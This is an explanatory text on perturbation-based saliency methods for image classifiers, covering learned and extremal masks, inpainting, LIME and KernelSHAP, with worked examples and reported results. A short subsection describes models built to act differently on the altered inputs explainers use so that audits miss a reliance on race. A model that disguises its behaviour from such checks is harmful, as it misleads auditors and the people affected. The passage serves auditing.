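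The method uses gradients to find the mask, but the mask describes how an edit changes the score rather than how sensitive the score is to small pixel changes. Similar edits can therefore test competing explanations. For a photograph of a truck, contrastive excitation backprop, which passes a signal backwards through the network, highlighted the rear bumper. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the truck's probability from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box based on the learned mask lowered it sharply. In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the network associates the class with spoons, which appeared more often than jars in the ImageNet examples they inspected.

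### How the 2017 masks performed

Fong and Vedaldi tested their method mainly on GoogLeNet, an image network from 2014. In one experiment, they drew the tightest box around the salient part of each method's map, blurred the box and measured the drop in the score. On average, their masks gave the smallest boxes that removed 80%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the score. The comparison favours their method somewhat, since they trained the masks with the same kind of blur.

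A second experiment partly addresses this concern. Fong and Vedaldi simplified the masks for 5,000 images into shapes with hard edges and applied them with all three replacements. The scores fell quickly each time, so the masks did not depend entirely on fine detail or on blur.

For localisation, they drew a box around the salient area and counted an error if it overlapped too little with the hand-drawn boxes. They compared three rules for deciding which part of the map counts as salient:

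| Method | Fraction of the map's range | Share of total saliency | Multiple of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 46.0% | 43.9% | 41.7% |
| Learned mask | 44.0% | 43.1% | 43.2% |
| Occlusion | 51.2% | 49.4% | 48.6% |

The learned mask's lowest error was 43.1%, compared with 41.7% for the gradient and 48.6% for occlusion. The mask had a lower error than the gradient under two of the three rules for drawing boxes and a higher error under the third. Fong and Vedaldi changed the mask's settings for this test and made it suppress the five most likely classes together, so that it covered more of the object.

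In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies on an object of the target class. On about 20,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects, the learned masks scored 37.49%, slightly above the gradient's 36.40%. Occlusion scored 44.50%, and always pointing to the centre of the image scored 27.93%.

Fong and Vedaldi did not expect their learned masks to do well in these tests, because the smallest region that destroys a prediction may be only part of the object, such as a dog's face. They also noticed that the penalties on the mask left small objects without a clear response. A version of occlusion with soft, blurred circles scored 45.41%, which suggests that the optimisation, rather than the blur, limited the learned masks' performance.

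### Extremal perturbations

The 2017 objective adds up the score, the size of the mask and its roughness, which have no common unit. Changing $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$ changes the mask, and nothing in the objective says which version to prefer. Fong and colleagues removed this trade-off in 2019 by fixing the area. For a chosen fraction $a$ of the image, they look for the mask that keeps the score as high as possible:

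$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \|m\|_1 = a|\Omega|}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; S(\Phi(x; m)).$$

Here $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of smooth masks. The method repeats the search for several mask areas, such as 5%, 10% and 20%. The extremal perturbation is the smallest of these masks that reaches a required score, usually the score of the original image. In principle, no smaller smooth mask can reach that score, but gradient descent may miss a better mask, so a smaller one may exist.

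To enforce the area, they sort the mask's values and compare them with the sorted values of an ideal mask. Suppose a mask has four pixels and should keep half of them. The ideal sorted values are (0, 0, 1, 1). The mask (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1) becomes (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9) after sorting, so its squared error is

$$0.1^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.22.$$

Reducing this error moves the mask towards the right area and its values towards 0 or 1. A large weight on the error makes the constraint hold almost exactly.

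Fong and colleagues also changed how the mask is smoothed. Ordinary blurring averages a mask value of 1 with its neighbours, which lowers it. They instead give each coarse cell a smooth bump and take the highest bump at each pixel, which keeps the peaks at 1. They optimise with a softened maximum because an exact one would pass gradients to only a few cells.

Comparing masks of different areas shows which parts of an object matter first. Masks limited to 5% of the image kept a banjo's fretboard or an elephant's tusk. In a picture of a porcupine, about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole photograph, so some of the remaining pixels lowered the class score. For 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the mask grew towards its extremal size.

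In a pointing game on the PASCAL VOC photographs with VGG16, extremal perturbations scored 88.0%, compared with 86.9% for RISE and 76.3% for the gradient. On COCO, they scored 51.5%, slightly above RISE but below Grad-CAM's 54.2%. Extremal masks contain mostly zeros and ones and so have no single highest point, so Fong and colleagues added up masks of four different areas, blurred the result, and scored this combined map rather than a single mask.

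Newer methods restrict the mask in other ways. *Extremal Contours* (2025) learns a centre and a smooth outline around it, whose radius is a sum of a few waves. It compares the network's internal representation of the original image with those of the preserved and deleted versions. A single outline gives a compact region but cannot isolate two distant objects without including what lies between them, so the paper also explores an extension to several objects. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) instead uses a new objective and penalty that allow more detailed masks, and also applies masks to text.

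### The problem of unrealistic images

*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) considers perturbation methods closer to faithful attribution than pure gradients because they measure what the model does when evidence is kept or removed. The main objection to perturbation methods is that the edited images don't resemble the training data. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, argue that a classifier's behaviour on such images is ill-defined, so explanations based on them are unsatisfactory.

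Editing an image can add evidence as well as remove it. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) reports a similar effect in 100,000 partly greyed images produced by LIME. The network assigned about 20% of them to three of its thousand classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom).

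Such effects can make the background look important. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's photographs, a grey patch over part of a freight car lowered its probability from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying much of the background while leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003. We can't tell from the drop alone whether the network relies on the background or can't interpret a picture full of grey shapes.

The opposite failure, in which the replacement leaves the object recognisable, is also common. Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photographs at the strength Fong and Vedaldi used, and the correct class still had an average probability of 0.32. For such images, a deletion mask may spread across the whole picture and still not remove the prediction.

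### Filling the gap with a plausible image

Generative infilling replaces the hidden region with content that a second network, an inpainter, predicts from the surroundings. In its ideal form, it averages the score over everything that could plausibly fill the gap:

$$S(x_{\setminus R}) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}_R \sim p(\cdot \mid x_{\setminus R})}\big[S(x_{\setminus R}, \hat{x}_R)\big],$$

where $x_{\setminus R}$ is the visible part of the image and $\hat{x}_R$ a possible filling for the region $R$.

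Chang and colleagues' method, FIDO, combines infilling with a mask search. It learns a probability of keeping each pixel, draws random masks from these probabilities, and fills the gaps with an inpainter. FIDO needed to replace fewer salient pixels to suppress the score with infilling than with blurred or random replacements. But boxes drawn around its maps had a localisation error of 57.0%, higher than the 46.9% for a fixed box in the centre of the image. Chang and colleagues argue that a compact map need not fill a box drawn around the whole object.

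Agarwal and Nguyen tested infilling more directly by adding the same inpainter to sliding-patch occlusion, LIME and a learned-mask method. They first removed the birds from 1,000 photographs and asked a classifier to name the species. It was correct for 92.3% of the originals and for the following shares of the edited images:

| Replacement for the bird | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Blur | 26.4% |
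| Grey | 13.3% |
| Infilling | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Infilling removed the bird more effectively than blur or grey. Noise scored even better, although it produced unrealistic images, so the measure shows how much recognisable evidence is left, not how natural the edit looks.

They then compared localisation errors on 2,000 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly:

| Method | Usual replacement | With infilling |
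|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% | 38.95% |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% |
| Learned mask, revised search | 24.4% | 24.03% |

All three methods improved slightly. Even the improved sliding patch did no better than drawing a box around the entire photograph, a trivial guess with an error of 38.56% or 39.7% (the paper gives both figures).

For learned masks, most of the improvement came from changing how the mask is found, rather than from the inpainter. Fong and Vedaldi's original method had an error of 29.35% in the same test, and adding an inpainter to it did not help in preliminary experiments. Agarwal and Nguyen therefore dropped the size penalty, the smoothness penalty, the jitter and the fixed number of steps. Their version starts from the untouched image and repeatedly removes the two mask cells with the largest gradients until the class probability falls to chance. This reduced the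 error to 24.4%, and adding the inpainter reduced it by a further 0.37 percentage points.

The evidence for the sliding patch is clearer. When a patch 53 pixels wide lay completely outside the box around the object, filling it with grey changed the probability by 0.09 on average, while infilling changed it by 0.04. This suggests that part of the background's apparent importance comes from the grey square itself. Infilling also made the maps more similar across five patch sizes on two of three measures.

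Researchers disagree about whether to use the deletion game or the preservation game with an inpainter. Chang and colleagues preferred preservation because deletion produced more artifacts in their maps. They suspect this is because raising the score of any of the 999 other classes is easier than supporting the correct one. Agarwal and Nguyen preferred deletion because inpainters learn to fill holes from the surrounding scene. When their inpainter had to fill in the background around a bird, it copied feathers and beaks into it. Fong and Vedaldi had also preferred deletion, because a low original score is difficult to raise without creating artifacts. These preferences depend on the replacement and the search, so they don't establish that one game is better in general.

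More recent inpainters also have limits. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to turn the image into an example of the classifier's second-choice class. The method fills at most half of the image, because Stable Diffusion often adds another object instead when the filled area is larger. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) reviews medical studies that use infilling to replace lesions with healthy tissue, a task for which an implausible edit would be of little use.

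Infilling also changes what the map measures, however good the inpainter is. A grey patch tests how the score changes when the region is hidden, while infilling tests how it changes when the region contains what its surroundings suggest. If a patch hides one wheel of a car, a good inpainter may paint another wheel, leaving the score unchanged even if the network relies on wheels. In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, the inpainter completed a freight car when the patch hid part of it.

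An infilled map also depends on both the classifier and the inpainter, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the inpainter's quality limits their explanations. To find out whether the classifier uses the wheel, a grey patch may be more informative despite its artifacts. Using both fills is a better test, since a region that matters with both is less likely to owe its importance to a grey edge or to what the inpainter drew. The extra computing time is moderate for a single photograph. Agarwal and Nguyen's sliding patch visits 4,356 positions, which takes about 15 minutes at their inpainter's speed of 0.2 seconds per image.

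## How does LIME estimate the contribution of an image region?

LIME hides random combinations of regions, much as RISE does, but then fits a linear model that predicts the target score from the list of visible regions. Each region's coefficient in this model is its attribution.

### The algorithm and its default settings

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the image version of LIME with its default settings:

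1. A segmentation algorithm called quickshift divides the image into superpixels. It treats each pixel as a point with three colour coordinates and two position coordinates, and groups points that lie close together. In their experiments this gave about 60 regions per image.
2. LIME makes 1,000 altered copies of the image. Each region stays in a copy with probability 1/2, and otherwise its mean colour replaces it.
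3. The network computes the target score of every copy.
4. Each copy gets a weight that is larger the more regions it keeps.
5. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, fits the scores.
6. The display highlights the regions with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

If a copy keeps $k$ of the $d$ regions, its weight is

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\big(1 - \sqrt{k/d}\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

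where the width $\nu$ is 0.25. Let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if copy $i$ keeps region $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $S_i$ be the score of copy $i$. The regression minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i\Big(S_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda\,\|\beta\|^2,$$

with $\lambda = 1$. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the attribution of region $j$, and $\beta_0$ is a constant that the map doesn't show.

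The weights are meant to make the model local by favouring copies that resemble the photograph, but randomly drawn copies rarely closely resemble it. With 60 regions, about 97% of the copies keep between 22 and 38 of them, and these copies have weights ranging only from 0.29 to 0.72. LIME therefore mostly describes how the network behaves when about half the photograph is missing.

Other versions of LIME use different settings, so two studies that report using LIME may have run quite different regressions. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the missing regions, measured distances between images rather than between lists of regions, and kept only 10 regions in the final model for their image example. The R version, documented in R-universe's *Package 'lime'*, also uses grey and sets a target of 50 superpixels. Xplique, a Python toolkit, draws only 150 samples by default and uses a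 Euclidean distance with a width of 45.

### What the coefficients converge to

With enough samples, the coefficients settle at a limit that Garreau and Mardaoui derive. The general formula is long, but it becomes simple when the width is so large that every copy counts equally:

$$\beta_j = 2\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[S]\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the copies that show region $j$, and the second is the average over all copies. Since half the copies show the region, the formula equals the average score with the region minus the average score without it. This difference is the effect of removing the region, averaged over every combination of the other regions. Occlusion measures the same effect with all the other regions visible.

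The first term is also what RISE computes, so LIME in this limit is RISE with the average score subtracted and the result doubled. The subtraction gives irrelevant regions a coefficient of zero. In the photograph of two dogs, either dog is enough for a score of 1 and the average score is 0.75, so each dog gets $2(1 - 0.75) = 0.5$ and a patch of grass gets $2(0.75 - 0.75) = 0$.

Like RISE, LIME can't distinguish this network from one that needs both dogs. Each dog would again get 0.5, and only the constant $\beta_0$ would change, from 0.25 to −0.25.

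For a linear score $S = \sum_u w_u x_u$, the limit doesn't depend on the width:

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} w_u\,(x_u - \bar{x}_u),$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in region $j$ and $\bar{x}_u$ is the value that replaces pixel $u$. Suppose a region has three pixels with values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 1, 2 and 3. Their mean is 0.4, so mean replacement gives a coefficient of $-0.2 + 0 + 0.6 = 0.4$. Black replacement gives $0.2 + 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.8$.

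### A shape split across several regions

Garreau and Mardaoui also study a simple shape detector. Its score is 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the photograph contains the shape, the shape spans $p$ regions, and the replacement is black. The score is then 1 only for copies that keep all $p$ regions.

If $p$ is 3, a copy keeps all three with probability 1/8. Among copies that keep one particular region, the probability is 1/4. The coefficient of each region is therefore

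$$2\left(\tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{1}{8}\right) = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

In general, LIME's coefficient for each of the $p$ regions is about $1/2^{p-1}$, even though removing any one of them from the photograph lowers the score from 1 to 0. Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME five times on an MNIST digit, with 1,000 samples each time, and the coefficients were close to the formula's values.

The fitted model for three regions is

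$$-\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}(z_1 + z_2 + z_3).$$

It predicts a score of 1/2 for the original photograph, in which all three are visible, but the true score is 1. LIME thus doesn't satisfy completeness. The poor fit is detectable because this model accounts for only 43% of the variance in the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the quality of the fit from the altered copies and showing the estimate to the user.

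The coefficients also depend on where the region boundaries fall. If one region contains all but one pixel of the shape, and a neighbouring region contains that pixel, both regions get a coefficient of 1/2. Shifting the boundary so that the first region includes that pixel changes the coefficients to 1 and 0.

Smaller regions would make the map more detailed but weaken the signal. If the shape spans ten regions, each gets a coefficient of 1/512, and on average only about one in 1,000 copies shows the whole shape. This is an extreme case, because a real network's score usually declines more gradually as parts disappear.

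### What the regions and their replacement can hide

Mean replacement leaves a region of uniform colour unchanged, so LIME gives it a coefficient near zero even if the network depends on it, as it might on the plain red surface of a road sign. Even a textured region has a limit coefficient of exactly zero if the model is linear and gives every pixel in the region the same weight, because replacing the pixels with their mean leaves their weighted sum unchanged. Replacing regions with grey would reveal the red surface's contribution but could hide that of a grey surface.

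A LIME map can't show any detail smaller than a superpixel, because all the pixels in a superpixel share one coefficient. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) points out that quickshift sometimes puts different objects in the same superpixel, especially in medical images and scenes with many overlapping objects. Noise and patterns such as zebra stripes also disrupt quickshift.

The coefficients also don't show which property of a region matters. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues note that the presence or absence of superpixels can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Hryniewska and colleagues tested such a property directly by changing the colour of a skin lesion in a photograph. The network's prediction switched from a common mole, with a probability of 55%, to a benign keratosis-like lesion, with a probability of almost 100%. A map of the original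 photograph could have highlighted the lesion without showing how much its colour mattered.

The choice of segmentation algorithm can change the map considerably. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) trained a network to detect malaria parasites in images of blood cells. They compared LIME's top region with an area that people had marked by hand in 85 infected cells that the network had classified correctly. They scored the overlap by dividing the area the two regions share by the total area they cover.

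| Segmentation | Mean overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The segmentation changed the map even though the network was the same throughout. The overlap measures agreement with people, so it doesn't show which map was more faithful to the network. Schallner and colleagues also tuned the algorithms to maximise this overlap, which puts the default version of quickshift at a disadvantage. They expect compact watershed to do worse on large, irregular features because it produces small regions of similar size.

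Regions of very different sizes cause another problem. LIME's default distance counts regions regardless of size, so hiding a large area of sky changes a copy's weight as much as hiding a shirt button. The *image segmentation* documentation for VisuaLIME, another implementation, therefore recommends measuring the distance between the images themselves when using Felzenszwalb's algorithm.

Hryniewska and colleagues instead let users outline the objects. Their program divides the areas inside and outside the outline separately, so no region crosses it and a lesion does not share a coefficient with healthy skin. The map then depends on the user's idea of the relevant object, which is a drawback if the network relies on a pattern that crosses the outline.

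### Why repeated runs disagree

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same photograph can highlight different regions. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, ran LIME ten times on each of 100 ImageNet photographs and compared the 20 regions with the largest coefficients. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the overlap between runs was only about 0.4, meaning that two lists shared about 11 of their 20 regions. Two random lists of 20 drawn from 60 regions would share about 7.

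Tan and colleagues attribute the instability to the weights. In their formula, a copy with $r$ missing regions has the weight

$$\pi = \exp(-r/\sigma^2).$$

With a kernel width of $\sigma = 0.25$, a copy that lacks one region has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and one that lacks 10 of 20 regions has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. These small weights shrink the regression's error term but not its ridge penalty, so the penalty dominates and pushes all the coefficients towards zero. In tests, the fitted model predicted nearly the same score for every copy.

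Giving every copy the same weight made LIME more stable. Removing the penalty instead helped only a little, because the tiny weights still left the regression with too little information. Ribeiro and colleagues, however, had expected the weighting to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise.

This diagnosis doesn't apply to the weights that Garreau and Mardaoui describe. Under their formula, a copy that lacks half its regions still has a weight of 0.5, so 1,000 copies have a total weight of about 500 and a penalty of 1 hardly matters. Different runs can still disagree because of ordinary sampling error. If the linear model typically misses a score by 0.2, the standard error of each coefficient is roughly

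$$\frac{2 \times 0.2}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.013.$$

Sixty coefficients that add up to 1 average only 0.017, so sampling error makes the order of the weaker regions partly random. Halving this error takes four times as many samples. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the coefficients converge, but their guarantee is too loose to help choose the number of samples, because it contains the factor $e^{4/\nu^2}$, which is about $6 \times 10^{27}$ at the default width.

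The remedy that Tan and colleagues propose is to sample near the photograph rather than sample widely and then discount the distant copies. One version, GLIME-Binomial, keeps each region with probability

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

and gives all copies the same weight. It converges to the same coefficients as LIME with their weights, and they report stable results with only 200 to 400 samples.

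The result for $\sigma = 0.25$ needs caution because the formula then removes a region with a probability of only about one in nine million. If we take the formula literally, nearly every run of 400 samples would consist entirely of unaltered photographs, so agreement between runs would not be evidence of a good explanation. The idea makes more sense at larger values of $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 1$, each region stays with probability $q \approx 0.73$, and each part of the three-region shape gets a coefficient of $0.73^2 \approx 0.53$ instead of 0.25. As $q$ approaches 1, the coefficient approaches the removal effect of 1.

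Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the image instead of replacing regions, so it needs no replacement colour. Its results are more stable than LIME's, but they measure how the score responds to small changes rather than to removal. Tan and colleagues show that SmoothGrad is a special case of their framework and approaches the raw gradient as the noise shrinks.

### KernelSHAP: the same regression with other weights

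Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values, which average each region's effect over all orders of adding the regions. Their method, KernelSHAP, drops the ridge penalty and gives a copy with $k$ of its $d$ regions visible the weight

$$\pi = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d - k)}.$$

The weight is infinite when $k$ is 0 or $d$. This forces the linear model to match the network exactly on the fully replaced image and on the original photograph, so the coefficients add up to the difference between the network's scores for those two images. Software can't use an infinite weight, but it can build the two conditions into the equations or, as *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) explains, use a large constant such as a million.

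The shape detector shows how much the weights matter. Its $p$ regions are interchangeable and their Shapley values must add up to 1, so each value is $1/p$.

| Regions the shape spans | Removal effect of each | LIME, large width | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

LIME's coefficients shrink much faster because most of its copies lack about half their regions, and such copies rarely contain the whole shape. KernelSHAP gives more weight to nearly empty and nearly complete images. With 60 regions, the copies that lack one region have about 15 times the total weight of those that lack 30.

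These differences matter only when regions interact. If the score is linear in the presence of the regions, any reasonable weights recover the same coefficients. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that replacing LIME's weights with Shapley weights significantly changed how the regression divided non-linear effects among features.

Lundberg and Lee regard LIME's weights as heuristic and prefer their own because these guarantee completeness and other axioms. That is a good reason to use KernelSHAP when completeness matters. But KernelSHAP also explains a photograph by dividing it into regions and replacing them, so it shares the problems those steps cause in LIME. For example, if a region of uniform color is replaced with its mean, its KernelSHAP coefficient is also zero.

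LIME and SHAP are closely related, but reviews may put them in different families. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) lists LIME under perturbation methods and SHAP under "feature-based" methods.

### Models built to mislead LIME

The difference between altered and real inputs also makes deliberate deception possible. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that behave one way on real data and another way on the altered copies that LIME and KernelSHAP produce. Both methods base their explanations mostly on the model's outputs for these copies, so the explanations don't describe the behaviour that affects people when the model is used.

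They demonstrated this with tables of data about criminal defendants, communities and loan applicants. In the test with defendants, the original model based its predictions entirely on race. The disguised version made the same kind of predictions for real people, but the explanations attributed them to features unrelated to race.

Slack and colleagues did not test image classifiers, but the same weakness plausibly exists in them, since a photograph with half its superpixels replaced by flat colour is easy to tell from an ordinary one. An auditor who doesn't trust a model's owner therefore can't rely on a LIME map alone. Comparing the model's predictions on real photographs that differ in the suspect feature would be a more direct test, because it doesn't use the altered copies that the disguise depends on.

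## When must the families agree, and when must they differ?

For a linear score, most of the families give the same map. The three-pixel classifier with weights of 4, 1 and −2 and no constant term gives the image (0.2, 1, 0.5) a score of 0.8. Gradient times input is (0.8, 1, −1). IG with a black baseline gives the same values because the gradient is constant along its path. Occlusion with a black one-pixel patch also gives them, since covering a pixel removes exactly that pixel's term from the score. LIME with one pixel per region, black replacement and no ridge penalty recovers the same values at any kernel width, because the scores it fits are already linear.

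Learned masks agree too, although they select pixels instead of scoring them. Without a smoothness penalty, the deletion game removes a pixel if its weight times its value exceeds the per-pixel penalty $\lambda$, and the preservation game keeps a pixel under the same condition. At $\lambda = 0.5$, both select the first two pixels.

Only the raw gradient, (4, 1, −2), ranks the first pixel highest; the other maps rank the second pixel above the first. No method can give both kinds of map, because the gradient is constant within a linear piece of a network while the score varies, and completeness requires the attributions to vary with the score. Srinivas and Fleuret proved in 2019 that no complete method can depend only on the weights of the piece that contains the image.

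The agreement also depends on the settings. With LIME's default mean-colour replacement, one-pixel regions never change, so every coefficient would be zero.

IG, occlusion and LIME agree whenever the score is a sum of separate functions of the pixels, even if those functions are nonlinear, because each method then credits a pixel with the change in its own function. They can disagree only when the pixels' effects depend on one another. For $x_1^2 + x_2$ at (0.5, 0.5), all three give (0.25, 0.5), while gradient times input gives (0.5, 0.5), which adds up to more than the score.

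### A score with a ceiling

The smallest useful example of such an interaction is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\ x_1 + x_2)$$

at the image (1, 0.5), with black as both the baseline and the replacement. The two pixels supply 1.5 units of evidence, but the score stops rising at 1.

The score is flat around the image, so the raw gradient is (0, 0), and so is gradient times input.

SmoothGrad averages a gradient that is (1, 1) at noisy copies whose pixels add up to less than 1 and (0, 0) at the rest. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 on each pixel, the sum has a standard deviation of about 0.71 and must fall by more than 0.5 to leave the flat region. The probability of this is 0.24, so the map is (0.24, 0.24). At a more usual noise level of 0.1, the probability is 0.0002.

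IG follows the points $(t, 0.5t)$. The two pixel values sum to 1 at $t = 2/3$, and after that the gradient is zero. Multiplying the average gradient of 2/3 by each pixel's distance from black gives (2/3, 1/3).

Occlusion compares the image with two edited copies. Blackening the first pixel lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, and blackening the second leaves it at 1, so the drops are 0.5 and 0.

LIME uses all four combinations of visible and black pixels. The score is 0 with neither pixel visible, 1 with only the first, 0.5 with only the second, and 1 with both, for an average of 0.625. The average is 1 when the first pixel is visible and 0.75 when the second is. By LIME's formula for a large width, the coefficients are $2(1 - 0.625) = 3/4$ and $2(0.75 - 0.625) = 1/4$. They equal the Shapley values, as they always do with only two regions.

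The deletion game minimises

$$\lambda(2 - m_1 - m_2) + \min(1,\ m_1 + 0.5\,m_2).$$

The loss is 1 if the mask keeps both pixels, $\lambda + 0.5$ if it removes only the first, and $2\lambda$ if it removes both. So for any $\lambda$ below 0.5, the best mask removes both pixels. Intermediate mask values do no better.

In the preservation game, keeping only the first pixel gives the full score with a penalty of $\lambda$. Adding the second pixel increases the penalty without increasing the score, so for any $\lambda$ below 1 the mask keeps only the first.

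| Method | First pixel | Second pixel | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0 | 0 | Would a tiny change to this pixel move the score? |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.24 | How steep is the score on average among noisy copies? |
| IG | 2/3 | 1/3 | How much of the rise from black comes from this pixel if both brighten together? |
| Occlusion | 1/2 | 0 | How far does the score fall if only this pixel turns black? |
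| LIME, large width | 3/4 | 1/4 | How far does it fall on average if the other pixel is black half the time? |
| Deletion game | removed | removed | What is the smallest removal that destroys the score? |
| Preservation game | kept | removed | What is the smallest part that keeps the score? |

Every entry is correct, but they support different conclusions about the second pixel. Occlusion and the preservation game mark it as irrelevant, while IG, LIME and the deletion game mark it as relevant. SmoothGrad rates it as highly as the first pixel because it doesn't account for pixel brightness.

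The same network produces no such conflict for the image (0.4, 0.3). All combinations of its pixels stay below the ceiling, so gradient times input, IG, occlusion and LIME all give (0.4, 0.3), and both masks select both pixels if $\lambda$ is small. Whether the methods agree therefore depends on the image as well as the network. Disagreement is most likely when there is more evidence than the prediction requires, which is common in confident predictions.

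### SmoothGrad as a local surrogate

SmoothGrad belongs to the gradient family and LIME to the surrogates, but Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that SmoothGrad matches a version of LIME. Their version, C-LIME, adds Gaussian noise to the input instead of removing regions. It gives all noisy copies equal weight and fits an ordinary linear regression without a penalty. If both methods use noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on every input, their expected attribution for input $i$ is

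$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(a_i,\ S(a))}{\sigma^2},$$

where $a$ is a noisy copy of the image.

For one input, the proof takes a few lines. The expression is the slope of the regression line, since a slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the input. To see that it is also the average gradient, let $p$ be the Gaussian density centred on the image $x$. Its derivative is $p'(a) = -(a - x)\,p(a)/\sigma^2$, so integrating by parts gives

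$$\int S'(a)\,p(a)\,da = -\int S(a)\,p'(a)\,da = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int (a - x)\,S(a)\,p(a)\,da.$$

The left side is SmoothGrad and the right side is the covariance divided by $\sigma^2$. In the ceiling example, a regression on noisy copies of the image would therefore also return (0.24, 0.24).

Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but integration by parts fails if the score jumps. For example, if a detector outputs 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, its gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold. For an image exactly at the threshold, SmoothGrad therefore returns zero, while the regression finds a slope of about $0.4/\sigma$. ReLU networks have kinks but no jumps, so the result holds for them.

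Methods that agree in expectation can still differ in practice because they need different numbers of samples. A regression without a penalty can determine its weights only if it has at least as many perturbed copies of the image as the image has inputs, often more than 100,000. SmoothGrad typically uses about 50. In the bounds that Agarwal and colleagues derive, the number of samples that suffices for SmoothGrad grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, while the number for C-LIME grows slightly faster than the number of inputs.

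The theorem also does not cover the version of LIME that people use on photographs, which removes whole regions. In the ceiling example, that version gives (3/4, 1/4).

### LIME and Integrated Gradients summed over regions

Garreau and Mardaoui found a looser link between region-removing LIME and IG. They approximate the network by a linear function whose weights are the average gradients on the straight line between the photograph and LIME's replacement image. Applying their formula for linear scores to this approximation gives

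$$\beta_j \approx \sum_{u \in J_j} \mathrm{IG}_u,$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in region $j$ and IG uses the replacement image as its baseline.

They tested the approximation on 1,000 images from each of two datasets by comparing lists of the regions with the largest positive values. The overlap is the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

| Network | Dataset | Overlap of top 5 | Overlap of top 10 |
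|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 8 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet challenge | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet challenge | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet challenge | 0.35 | 0.36 |

An overlap of 0.35 means two lists of five share about 2.6 regions. Random lists drawn from 60 regions would have an overlap of about 0.05, so even for InceptionV3 the two methods agree more than they would by chance. The agreement is still too weak for one method to replace the other, and Garreau and Mardaoui report that the values themselves differ considerably.

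Some of the gap may be numerical, since IG used only 20 steps and repeated runs of LIME disagree with each other. Without knowing how much two runs of LIME on the same photographs overlap, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the methods.

Garreau and Mardaoui describe the link between LIME and IG for smooth models. It disappears for a random forest, whose score is a step function with a gradient of zero, so IG returns zero everywhere while LIME still detects the steps. The two methods can also differ on a smooth model. The product of ten pixel values is smooth, but at an image of ten white pixels IG gives each pixel 0.1, while LIME at a large width gives each about 0.002. The approximation holds only when the score is nearly linear between the replacement image and the photograph.

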